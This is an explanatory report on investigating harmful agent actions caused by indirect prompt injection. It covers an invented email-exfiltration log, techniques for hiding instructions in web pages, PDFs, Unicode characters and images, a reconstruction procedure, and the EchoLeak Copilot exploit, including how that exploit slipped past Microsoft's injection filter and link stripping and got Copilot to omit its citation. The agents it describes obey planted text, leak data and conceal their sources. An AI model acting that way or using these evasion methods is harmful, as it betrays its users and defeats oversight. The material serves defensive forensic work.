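# Tracing harmful agent actions to injected instructions in retrieved content

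## How retrieved text becomes an agent's action, and what an investigator must find

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool call, such as opening an email or searching a folder, and reads the result before choosing the next one. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email, a file or a tool description, and the agent follows them as if they had come from its user. If harm results, an investigator has to work backwards from the harmful act through everything the agent read to find the item that carried the instruction, how it reached the model and, where possible, who planted it.

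Research on this kind of tracing is new. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do, and only five of them were published before 2023.

### The loop and the context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt from the user's request and text the user never typed, including standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and notes on the working folder. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program, not the model, executes the call, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message to the user. One request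 can involve hundreds of tool calls.

A model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the old one word for word, with the latest results at the end, so an email that the agent opened early on is still in the context many calls later. The exception is compaction, in which Codex replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter stand-in. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) formally defines a run as a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where each step is a triple of a tool, its arguments and its result. The context at step i, written Γᵢ, is the concatenation of all earlier inputs, outputs and model reasoning. The model's choice at step i can depend on anything in Γᵢ, so any item the agent has read so far is a possible cause of what it does next.

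### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. A database that receives a parameterised query, for instance, never runs the user-supplied part as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The post gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling it to approve the application. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without them can manipulate into acting on their behalf. On this view, developers can reduce the risk but may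 never remove it.

Developers try to supply the missing boundary between instructions and data mostly by marking text according to its source. Role tags in the context label one stretch as the user's words and another as a tool's output, and training teaches the model to give them different weight. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that Hines and colleagues (2024) reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2% by flagging untrusted text, though they also warned that an attacker who learns a fixed scheme can imitate it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

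Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how tags affect the internal activations of several models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags (system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant, and tool output) and trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations which tag surrounded a given token. Because the wording was the same in every class, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave it text written in the style of a user's message but wrapped in a tool-output tag. In three of the models, the classifier scored this text as between 79% and 88% user, when it would have scored it close to 0% if the tags governed how the model represented the text.

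The role confusion scores also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, and nearly a third of attempts failed even where confusion was highest, so role confusion can't be the full explanation. But it does mean that a "tool output" label in a log can be accurate about where a piece of text came from and still be a poor guide to how the model treated it.

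### Where the attack comes from and how often it works

The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and at first the attacker was the user, who typed text that hijacked an application's purpose. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that anyone who can get text into the documents an application retrieves can also try to steer the model. They named this indirect prompt injection. They built a mock assistant that could read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes, and showed that an incoming email could make it forward the malicious text to other people. They also steered Microsoft's Bing Chat with text on a web page that visitors could not see. These demonstrations used the models of early 2023 and did not measure how often the attack would work.

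The 2023 paper "Not What You've Signed Up For" lists four routes by which injected instructions can reach a model, and the list has held up well. Text can sit on a public page until a search retrieves it. An attacker can send it by email. A user can paste it in without noticing. A short instruction in one place can also make the model fetch a longer one from somewhere else, in which case an investigator has to find both.

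Criminals have since adopted the idea. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Phishing emails followed in October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual bait for people.

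Finds like these show that people are attempting injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the security firm Gray Swan AI, gives better evidence of how often they succeed. It describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 worked, about 3%. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 5, which show no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate on a Gray Swan test that allows the attacker 15 tries. The two Gray Swan exercises differ, so their results can't be read as a trend. Even a 2% success rate is a concern, because sending the same email to ten thousand inboxes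 costs almost nothing.

The contest also tested concealment. Users tend to see only the agent's final message, which can look normal even when an attack has done damage. Investigations therefore often begin when someone other than the user notices a side effect.

### An invented log

In a fictional case, a user at a company asks an agent to summarise recent emails from suppliers and set reminders for any payments due. The log records six tool calls.

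| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read email E1 | A genuine supplier's invoice enters the context |
| 2 | Read email E2 | An attacker's message enters the context; it states that finance records must be copied to an outside "audit" address |
| 3 | Search for bank details | The search returns a list of files, F1 among them |
| 4 | Read file F1 | The company's own finance records enter the context |
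| 5 | Create a calendar reminder | The user gets a reminder to pay the invoice in E1 |
| 6 | Send an email | The contents of F1 go to the outside address |

Step 6 is the anomalous action, the harmful or unexplained call where the investigation starts. The sentence about audit copies is the payload, the span of text that carries the attacker's instruction. E2, the item that held the payload, is the injection source. Step 2, where the payload first entered the context, is the injection point. Steps 3, 4 and 6 form the attack chain, the calls that the payload caused, in order, without the legitimate calls in between.

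Several of these calls look innocent. Opening E2 at step 2 was appropriate, since the user had asked for supplier emails and E2 was disguised as one. Step 3 could look like diligence by an agent that had payment reminders to write. Step 5 is legitimate, though it falls between two steps of the attack.

### Explanations other than an attack

An investigator has to rule out ordinary causes before looking for an attacker. The user may have asked for the action, perhaps in an earlier message or a standing instruction. The model may have made a mistake, or the software around it may have a bug.

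The user's own request can be hard to rule out as the source of an action, because people do give documents authority. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "pay the bill in bill.txt". That request authorises the file to supply only a payee and an amount. Someone who asks an agent to configure a system according to a manual goes further and authorises the manual to set the steps. Whether text that tells the agent what to do is an injection therefore depends on what the user delegated. In the invented log, the user wanted a summary and some reminders, and neither request lets a supplier's email determine where finance records go. If the user had asked the agent to deal with whatever the suppliers needed, it would be much less clear whether the email had that authority.

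Agents sometimes blunder, departing from the task without any attack. Yao and colleagues checked 100 logs that contained no injection and compared the agent's decisions with what the user had asked for. Of the 394 decisions they could assess, 25 (about 6%) were genuine departures from the request. An action that falls outside the request is therefore weak evidence of injection on its own. The action at step 6 is less likely to be a blunder because it was so specific. A model might email a file to the wrong person by mistake, but it would be unlikely to pick by chance the one outside address that appears in E2.

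An investigator checks for a bug differently, by comparing the call the model requested with the call that took place. If the model asked the mail tool to send the user a summary, but the tool attached F1 and picked the wrong recipient, the fault is in the tool, and reading the context won't reveal it.

The remedy for a harmful action depends on its cause. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-Researcher, a research agent, wrote a report containing false information after completing several other tasks correctly. The analyst considered three possible causes: the model had made something up, an attacker had altered the web pages it visited, or someone had poisoned the user's collection of reference documents. The log was detailed enough to rule out the first two. The user then needed to know which of possibly hundreds of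 files to delete.

### What remains to find once the attack is certain

If an injection did happen, the investigator still has to determine which item carried the payload, which span of text within that item was the payload, by what route it entered, and who planted it.

Detecting an attack answers none of these questions, and a method that detects nearly every attack can still miss many of the injection points. Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks into five months of ordinary agent records, with 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls, and tested eight methods on tracing 100 of the attacks. AuthGraph detected all 100 and found the right injection point for 68. NeuroTaint, the tool that *Ghost in the Agent* introduced, detected 98 and found the injection point for 40. Codex, told only to read the logs and investigate, detected 93 and found the injection point for 70. The team's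 own system, AgentTracer, detected 98 and found the injection point for 94.

The ranking calls for some caution because the team rebuilt several rival methods from their published descriptions where no complete code was available. Also, NeuroTaint is mainly designed to decide whether untrusted content influenced a sensitive call, which is a slightly different task from identifying a line in a log. But all eight methods, including the top-ranked one, detected more attacks than they located.

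Finding the exact span matters because a malicious email can be mostly harmless, with one bad sentence in a long and genuine-looking thread. Searching for commands can miss that sentence. E2, for example, gives no order; it states a rule about audit copies, and the agent acts on it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* observes that current defences look for instructions, so a text that only makes a false claim can get past them. Such claims don't always work, though. The same source reports an experiment by Thornton (2026) in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

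The route starts before the injection point. Step 2 in the log shows when E2 reached the model, but not how it got into the mailbox, and a company that wants to block the route needs to know both. The agent's records may also contain little evidence of who planted E2. *Ghost in the Agent* assumes an attacker who can publish a web page, send an email or add an entry to a shared database, but has no access to the agent. Any traces such an attacker leaves will mostly be in other people's systems.

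### The source of the data and the source of the instruction

In this case, an investigator who only traces the leaked text to its source will identify the wrong item. The text that left the company at step 6 does match F1, and the agent did read F1 at step 4, but F1 is the company's own file and contains no instruction. The investigator might then restrict access to F1 and leave E2 in the inbox, where the agent could read it again the next time somebody asks for a summary.

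The agent got the data from F1 and the instruction from E2, and tracing one need not lead to the other. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish what influences an outcome from what supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. E2 likewise caused the agent to send the records but gave it no good reason to do so.

Data tracing can still help here. The recipient's address at step 6 also came from E2, and an investigator who traced every argument of the call separately would find the match. But this depends on the payload leaving something distinctive behind. It left nothing distinctive at step 3, because a search for bank details repeats nothing specific to E2.

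The published examples have the same problem. In the NeuroTaint paper, Cai and colleagues describe a poisoned search result that makes an agent send its findings to an outside server instead of passing them to a code-running tool as it normally would. They say that attacks of this kind leave "no data footprint" in the final call. Their own example doesn't fully fit that description, since the server's address appears in both the poisoned result and the call, but the material sent is the agent's ordinary research, and nothing in it points back to the attacker.

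In a cleaner case from Yao and colleagues, the user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a repository. The release page contains an instruction, and the agent registers the attacker's access key, reads the user's emails, verifies the account and clears its own working memory, all while continuing the upload. An audit that starts from the memory-clearing call has no data to follow, because that call takes no arguments.

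Asking the agent won't settle the matter either. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, has the agent cite the sources of the values it uses. Its instructions to the reviewing model warn that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read and then attribute the value to the user's prompt. An agent that did this at step 6 would name the user as the source of the "audit" address and would not mention E2.

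### Why the search is hard

A patient reader can find E2 in a minute when there are only six steps and two emails. Real logs are harder to search. In the records Yao and colleagues assembled, ordinary tool calls outnumbered those of any one attack by about 3,000 to one.

An agent may also paraphrase what it reads. If it summarizes E2 as a note that finance wants copies for audit, and then acts on the note, a search for E2's wording will find nothing after step 2. The context usually contains several retrieved items, and more than one may have been necessary for the action. Without F1 the agent would have had nothing to send, so F1 passes a naive test of causation as easily as E2 does. If the agent stores the instruction in its memory, the harm may occur days later in a different conversation, and that day's log will not contain E2.

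The log may not contain what the investigator needs. David C advises developers to record enough to spot suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and every tool call. In the study of GPT-Researcher, Cai and colleagues found that developers often record less than this, because they don't foresee which calls will matter in an attack or because they switch off complete logging to reduce computing costs or protect privacy.

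## Recovering the text the model received

An investigator who suspects email E2 in the invented log will probably open it in a mail program, which shows the rendered view, meaning what a person sees. The agent acted on the received text, the exact text its software passed to the model, which can differ from the rendered view. If the attacker wrote the sentence about audit copies in white letters on a white background, the investigator will see an ordinary supplier's message and dismiss it. A screenshot has the same problem because it captures only the rendered view.

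The model can receive different content from what the user sees even when no one has tampered with the file. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, describes a budget spreadsheet that stores its total as 1,000,000 but has a number format that makes Excel display $1,000, a common way of showing figures in thousands. Li tested seven extractors (programs that turn a file into text) on a spreadsheet like this, and six passed on the stored number. An agent using one of those six would work with a figure a thousand times larger than the one its user saw, and an investigator could not find the cause from a screenshot.

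### From the item to the prompt

The best evidence is a log of the finished prompt, because it contains whatever the model received. If the developers didn't keep one, the investigator has to start with the original item and retrace each step between it and the prompt, since any step can add or remove text.

| Step | What it can add or change | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | A version of the page that the server sends only to agents | Text that appears only after the page's scripts run |
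| Parsing | Comments, metadata and hidden elements | The styling that hid them |
| Text extraction | Speaker notes, hidden rows, invisible PDF text | Footers, text boxes, the position of words on the page |
| Cleaning | Lookalike characters converted to ordinary ones | Zero-width characters, hidden elements |
| Chunking (splitting into passages) | Repeated text where passages overlap | The surrounding sentences |
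| Retrieval | Passages from other documents alongside this one | Every passage that ranks too low |
| Truncation | A note that the text is incomplete | Whatever exceeds the length limit |
| Prompt assembly | Source labels and standing instructions | The boundary between items, if the software doesn't mark it |

The losses matter because an item can contain a payload that never reaches the model. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for injections in social-media content, uses a typical version of this path. Its software cuts pages into passages of fixed size, can strip out hidden elements and zero-width characters, and gives the model the 3, 5 or 10 passages that best match the question. A payload in the eleventh-best passage would be in the page and the search index, but not in the model's context. Splitting is common because the HTML source of a page is usually long, as *Confundo*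 (2026) points out.

A retrieved page can also be too long for a model to process. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same web pages in several forms. With the server's full response as input, 25.8% of runs ended in an error because the text was too long for some models, compared with 0.7% when software had first reduced the page to plain text.

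### Hidden text in web pages and emails

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how people hide instructions on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion URLs, added results from two services that scan the internet, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as HTML comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical lines that a server sends before the page). Headers held 7,887 of the 15,387 instructions, so an investigator who saved each page's HTML but not its headers would have lost just over half. But instructions in headers would never reach the model if the agent passed it only the page's text.

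Most of the remaining instructions were in ordinary page elements, and these were usually concealed too. When the researchers loaded these pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 concealed instructions and 236 visible ones. The most common method was matching the text's colour to its background (2,397 cases), followed by covering the text with another element, placing it outside the visible area, and shrinking it. Many pages combined several of these methods.

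Hidden instructions don't always come from attackers. Thousands came from site owners who wanted to keep scrapers away from their content or to unmask bots, while only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

Attackers hide instructions in emails in similar ways. Mascellino reported on phishing emails found by Barracuda, which named HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, zero-width characters and Base64 as frequent techniques. Base64 encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a search for suspicious words will miss it. One invoice email contained a hidden block instructing the assistant to add a fake priority action, changing a vendor's payment details, to its summary. Attackers use the same methods against coding agents in pull-request comments and rules files.

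### PDFs and office files

A PDF stores its characters as numeric codes. A viewer displays a page by looking up the shape the font gives each code. Software that extracts the text can use a separate table that assigns a letter to each code. The PDF standard doesn't require the shapes and letters to match, so a page can show an R where the extracted text has an A.

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 gaps of this general kind between display and extraction. Some rely on invisible text. In others, every word is visible, but the extractor returns different words or the same words in a different order. Searching for white or tiny text would not reveal these.

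They tested the gaps on 16 PDF programs, and even the most resistant, Adobe Acrobat, was vulnerable to 9. They then submitted PDFs to seven commercial AI services, where between 12 and 21 of the gaps changed the model's answer at least once. As a control, they removed the gaps from the files and ran the test another 1,260 times. The planted text never appeared in an answer. Because they planted false claims and wrong answers rather than commands, the results are little evidence of whether models obey hidden instructions, but they are good evidence that text nobody can see reaches the model.

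The number of gaps a model was open to depended on how the file reached it. GPT-5.4 was open to 21 gaps through OpenAI's own API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Gemini 3's web chat was open to none when the document had 1, 40 or 80 pages, but to 21 when it had 120. Liu and Ming suspect that the service reads images of the pages in short documents and switches to extracted text in long ones, without telling the user. An investigator who uploaded only the suspicious page of a long document could therefore wrongly conclude that the model never received the payload.

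Office files can hide text in even more places. Li tested ten extractors and found 19 kinds of location where at least one extracts hidden text, such as hidden rows. Li also found 12 kinds where at least one drops visible text, such as footers. In one test document, a hidden "un" sits directly before the visible word "authorized", so the extracted text reads "unauthorized".

To check that extraction caused the wrong answers and not the model's reasoning, Li kept the model and the question fixed and changed only the extracted text. Three models gave the attacker's answer in all ten trials in each of the four scenarios when given text from the doctored files, and always answered correctly when given text from clean files. The experiment used few documents, but another explanation seems unlikely.

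*PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, reports that ChatGPT could even read PDF text placed outside the page's boundaries.

Converting a PDF to text can also discard the coordinates, fonts and drawing instructions that would show a sentence was invisible, as Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs*. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and trained a detector on both the text and the file's structure. It correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced test set, but they caution that this doesn't establish how it would do on real files, since they made all the PDFs themselves. The original file is worth keeping even without their detector, because the received text alone can show an investigator that the payload was there but not that anyone hid it.

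### A quiz with a sixth problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment with an algebra quiz. The quiz had five printed problems and an optional challenge, and it came in two PDF versions whose pages looked the same. The second version had extra material, including a sixth problem (an easy quadratic equation), in its text layer, the machine-readable text that lets people search a PDF and copy from it. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, received each version in a fresh session, with a request for a complete worked answer sheet and no mention of hidden text.

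With the first version, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the second, both also solved the sixth problem, though they noticed something odd. Claude wrote that the sixth problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, and then solved the problem anyway.

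The sixth answer shows that the hidden text reached both assistants, since neither could have got that problem from the printed page. Howard couldn't see what their software had extracted. The same text layer also contained instructions for the assistants to identify their provider and version and to deal with a cryptographic signature. Neither visibly did so, but that doesn't show that those instructions failed to reach them.

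The test had one run per assistant per version, and four answer sheets are too few to estimate a failure rate. Howard also had no control over how either assistant processed the PDF. It is debatable whether the assistants did anything wrong, because the user had asked for a complete answer sheet. A conscientious human helper who found an extra problem might well have solved it and mentioned where it was, as Claude did.

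### Characters that no font draws

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called a code point, includes a block of tag characters that mirror ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), virtually no font displays them, but several leading models have read them as text. Each tag character's code point is its ASCII counterpart's plus hexadecimal E0000.

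| Letter | Ordinary code point | Tag character |
|---|---|---|
| P | U+0050 | U+E0050 |
| E | U+0045 | U+E0045 |
| A | U+0041 | U+E0041 |
| R | U+0052 | U+E0052 |

If an apparently blank stretch of text contains the code points U+E0050, U+E0045, U+E0041 and U+E0052, an investigator can subtract hexadecimal E0000 from each to get the ASCII codes for the word PEAR.

Attackers can also hide text without tag characters, by using one zero-width character as a 0 and another as a 1, with eight of them per letter. They can also use the 256 variation selectors, which normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. These make no visible difference to ordinary letters, according to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025). *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting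 characters, of which 130 left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file. Other programs may display some of these, so it can help to open a suspicious file in more than one editor.

Models don't often follow invisible instructions without help. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and collected 8,308 responses. Without hints or tools, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. Some models complied almost every time, but only when the prompt also gave information about the encoding, which an attacker who controls only a document may struggle to arrange. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, so current models may behave differently.

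The test also showed that models that complied with the help of the tool had usually written code to decode the invisible characters. That code would appear among the tool calls in an agent's log, and it is worth looking for because it would be far stronger evidence than the characters alone.

### Images that change when they shrink

When an agent looks at an image, the investigator needs the pixels the model received, which may differ from those in the original file. Software often shrinks images first, and an attacker can design a picture whose text appears only after shrinking.

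Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made 300 images that hid instructions in busy textures such as foliage and woven fabric. An attack succeeded if a model did not report the instruction at 512×512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. Across four commercial models, 58.75% of attacks succeeded at 64×64, 17.68% at 128×128 and 5.60% at 336×336, so the method mostly needs more drastic shrinking than many systems may apply. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a much higher rate, 84.5% across several scaling factors, but its method refines each image using the target model's responses, whereas Zhao and colleagues fixed their images before showing them to any of the four models.

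They also put the images on web pages and sent agents to visit the pages. An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with a baseline of 2.33%.

To check a suspicious image, an investigator can shrink it to several sizes and see whether new text appears. Zhao and colleagues used this principle to build a detector that compares the full-size image with nine smaller copies. It caught 26 of the 43 test attacks that worked without it and rejected none of 70 clean images. A positive result is therefore informative, but an image that passes may still contain an attack.

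*When Agents See Differently* (2026) notes that some phone agents read accessibility descriptions that never appear on the screen. Others work from screenshots, where an attacker can write text in such low contrast that users overlook it. The agent's screenshot contains the payload, but a person glancing at it may also miss it.

### Pages that differ by visitor or by day

A server can send agents a different page from the one it sends people, a practice known as cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how servers can tell visitors apart by reading the user-agent string, in which visiting software identifies itself, looking up the visitor's IP address, or checking whether the visitor runs JavaScript. An investigator who opens the link in an office browser won't look like the agent on these checks and gets the harmless page. Repeating the request with the agent's user-agent string, from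 the agent's network, may retrieve the injected instructions. If it doesn't, the agent may still have received them, because the attacker may have since stopped serving them.

Pages also change for ordinary reasons. Khodayari and colleagues took most of their pages from an October 2025 crawl. By January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions they had found in HTML elements, about 34%, were gone. Some had been in job advertisements that had since expired. The researchers rechecked these pages by hand in a normal browser, in case some sites had shown their automated browser a different version. Tool descriptions can also change after a user has approved them.

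### A recovery procedure

Because live items change, preservation comes first.

1. Save the item as raw bytes before anyone converts or edits it, and record the time. For a web page, include the server's headers. For an email, take the message source and not a forwarded copy, which may have lost hidden parts. Then compute a hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly differ if even one byte does. The hash lets others confirm that nobody has altered the copy since. It can't show that the agent received the same bytes unless the agent's software recorded a hash of its own at the time.

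2. Repeat the extraction with the same software, version and settings. Versions do matter: Liu and Ming found GPT-5.4 open to 21 gaps and GPT-5.5 to 18. Coding agents are harder to reproduce because they choose their tools afresh on each run. One slide with rearranged text boxes misled GitHub's Copilot CLI in three of ten trials, as Li reports, so the investigator should rerun the exact commands in the log. Where extraction happens inside a closed commercial service, test files can help to identify the software. A four-page PDF that Liu and Ming designed produced a different result in each of their 16 programs, though in a live service it would point to a family of programs at best.

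3. List every non-printing character in both the original and the extracted text, with its code point and position, before any cleaning step removes it. Some will be innocent. Emoji and several Indian scripts use zero-width joiners legitimately.

4. Render the saved file as an image, read the text off it with character-recognition software, and compare that with the extracted text. The order of the words needs checking as well as the words themselves. One of Li's slides reads "Contractor indemnifies Client" on screen and comes out of some extractors with the two parties swapped.

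5. If the live version has changed, look for other copies in the agent's cache, the search index, the mail server or a public archive.

Many of the differences found by the comparison in step 4 will be unrelated to an injection. In a sample of 2,229 real files from government and open-data collections, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and hidden text in 7% of Word documents. The investigator can use a mismatch to locate text worth examining, but then has to judge from the wording whether that text could have prompted the anomalous action.

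Public archives are a useful source of earlier copies of a page. Khodayari and colleagues looked for Internet Archive copies of their affected pages from 3, 6 and 12 months before the crawl, and found them for between 89% and 95% of the pages, depending on the date. Of the copies from 3 months before, 93% already contained an injection, so an archive can also help to date a payload. However, these pages were public and a large crawler had already found them. An archive is much less likely to have a copy of a page that an attacker set up last week for a single target. A cloaking server can also recognise the archive's crawler and send it different content.

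If the procedure works, the investigator can show that E2 contained the sentence about audit copies and that the sentence was in the context before step 6. A logged prompt shows this directly, while a reconstruction shows only that the same software, given the same file, would have delivered the sentence. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the investigator matched the original conditions.

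Neither shows that the sentence caused the agent to send the finance records. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and had 13 models summarise the pages. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when given its HTML, which preserves signs that the text was hidden. Many of these injections were crude, and a payload written for a particular agent might succeed more often. Still, most of the payloads that reached a model in this study did not affect its behaviour, and finding out whether the payload in E2 affected the agent requires experiments on the model itself.

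## What exploit reports and audit logs show about office assistants

A company that uses a commercial office assistant usually can't log the finished prompt or rerun the extraction, because the vendor runs the software. The company's investigator has to work from its mailboxes and files, any network traffic it records, and the audit log the vendor provides.

Published exploits help show how much a victim's investigator could recover from this evidence, because the researchers wrote the payload themselves and know which item contained it and what it made the assistant do. But researchers publish the attacks that worked, often without a success rate, and rarely include the victim's logs. Readers mostly have to infer what those logs would have contained from how the attack worked and what the vendor says it records.

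### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, stored files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites, and adding what it finds to the model's context. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email that Copilot may later retrieve.

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that a single email could make Copilot leak data. Microsoft registered the flaw under the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of the attack.

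1. The attacker sent an email from outside the company. Microsoft's filter for indirect prompt injections, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks or XPIA, should have kept the email from the model. It failed because the instructions read as if they were meant for the person receiving the email, and never mentioned AI or Copilot.

2. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot's search returned the attacker's email along with genuine material.

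3. The email told its reader to take the most sensitive information available and put it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites from its answers, but it overlooked a less common way of writing them.

4. The employee's browser tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared. The page allowed images only from approved domains, so Aim Labs sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and that fetches other addresses on request. The attacker's server then received a request with the stolen data in its address.

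The attack improved in stages. The first version required the user to click a link, and a later one required them to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. In the version that used the Teams service, the user only had to ask Copilot a question. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on Aim Labs' account, the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image.

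Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public in June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, while Reddy and Gujral report only that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw in the wild. Microsoft could check this better than any customer could, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service.

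### The email Copilot did not cite

Copilot normally names the items it used for an answer, and a user who doubts the answer will probably check those references first. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction, worded as if for the email's recipient, never to refer to the email for compliance reasons. Copilot followed it, so anyone checking the references would not have found the source of the injection.

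Reddy and Gujral classify this as a failure of security logging, but it would be safer not to treat the references as a log at all. If text in the context can make Copilot omit a reference, an attacker can influence the references, and an investigator can't use a missing reference to rule out an item. An agent's own explanation of where it got a value has the same weakness.

The omission could still help an investigator who has a separate list of what Copilot read. Any item on that list that is missing from the references is worth checking. Most such items will be harmless, since a search often returns more than is needed for the answer.

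### The email that matched many questions

An attacker who plants an email can't choose what the employee will ask. Many retrieval systems convert each passage of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An email about one subject will be close to only a few questions.

Ravia describes two ways around this, under the name "RAG spraying" (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds retrieved text to a model's prompt). The attacker can send many emails on different subjects or, as Aim Labs did, one long email that the system will split into many passages.

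Aim Labs first considered spreading the passages out by altering characters at random. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7, lower than the score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. But Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't tell where it would place the altered passages. They used a simpler method instead, repeating the same instructions in the email under headings that each promised a complete guide to a subject such as onboarding, HR questions or leave of absence. Copilot then retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

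These headings make tracing harder. Suppose an employee asks about parental leave and Copilot's answer leaks a password. The outside email that Copilot opened has a section on leave of absence, so the retrieval looks routine to an investigator. The investigator also can't tell from the employee's question when the email arrived, which could have been weeks earlier.

If an attacker sends the same instructions in many emails, deleting the one that Copilot retrieved leaves the others in the mailbox. Duplicates also complicate causal tests that remove one item at a time. However, a person who opens an email with the same paragraph under a dozen unrelated headings is unlikely to mistake it for normal correspondence.

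### Working back from the answer

The best starting point for tracing EchoLeak would probably have been a stored copy of Copilot's answer. It would have contained an image address that included company data and the name of the attacker's server. The payload had to supply that name, so searching the mailbox for it should have led to the attacker's email.

Network records would have been less helpful. The browser's request went to a Microsoft Teams domain, so a log of domain names would have looked normal in any office that uses Teams. The full address contained the evidence, but a company would have that address only if it decrypted and recorded its employees' web traffic.

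### Microsoft's audit record

Both of these starting points depend on someone noticing an odd answer or request. An investigator can search more systematically with the audit log. When a company has auditing switched on, Microsoft logs the user, time and application each time someone uses Copilot. Several of the log fields listed in Microsoft's documentation help identify the injection's source or route.

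| Field | What it contains | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AccessedResources | Each file, email or other item Copilot accessed, with its identifier, name, location and the action taken | Which item, by giving a list of candidates; partly the route, from the location |
| XPIADetected (one for each accessed resource) | True if Microsoft detected an injection in that item | Which item |
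| Messages | Identifiers for the user's prompt and Copilot's responses | None directly; helps to find the text of the conversation |
| JailbreakDetected (within Messages) | True if the user's prompt contained a jailbreak attempt, meaning an attempt to override the model's rules | The route, if the payload arrived as a prompt |
| Contexts | The file, chat or meeting the user was in at the time | The route, and sometimes the item |
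| AISystemPlugin | Plugins used, including a value for web search | The route, if the payload came from the web |

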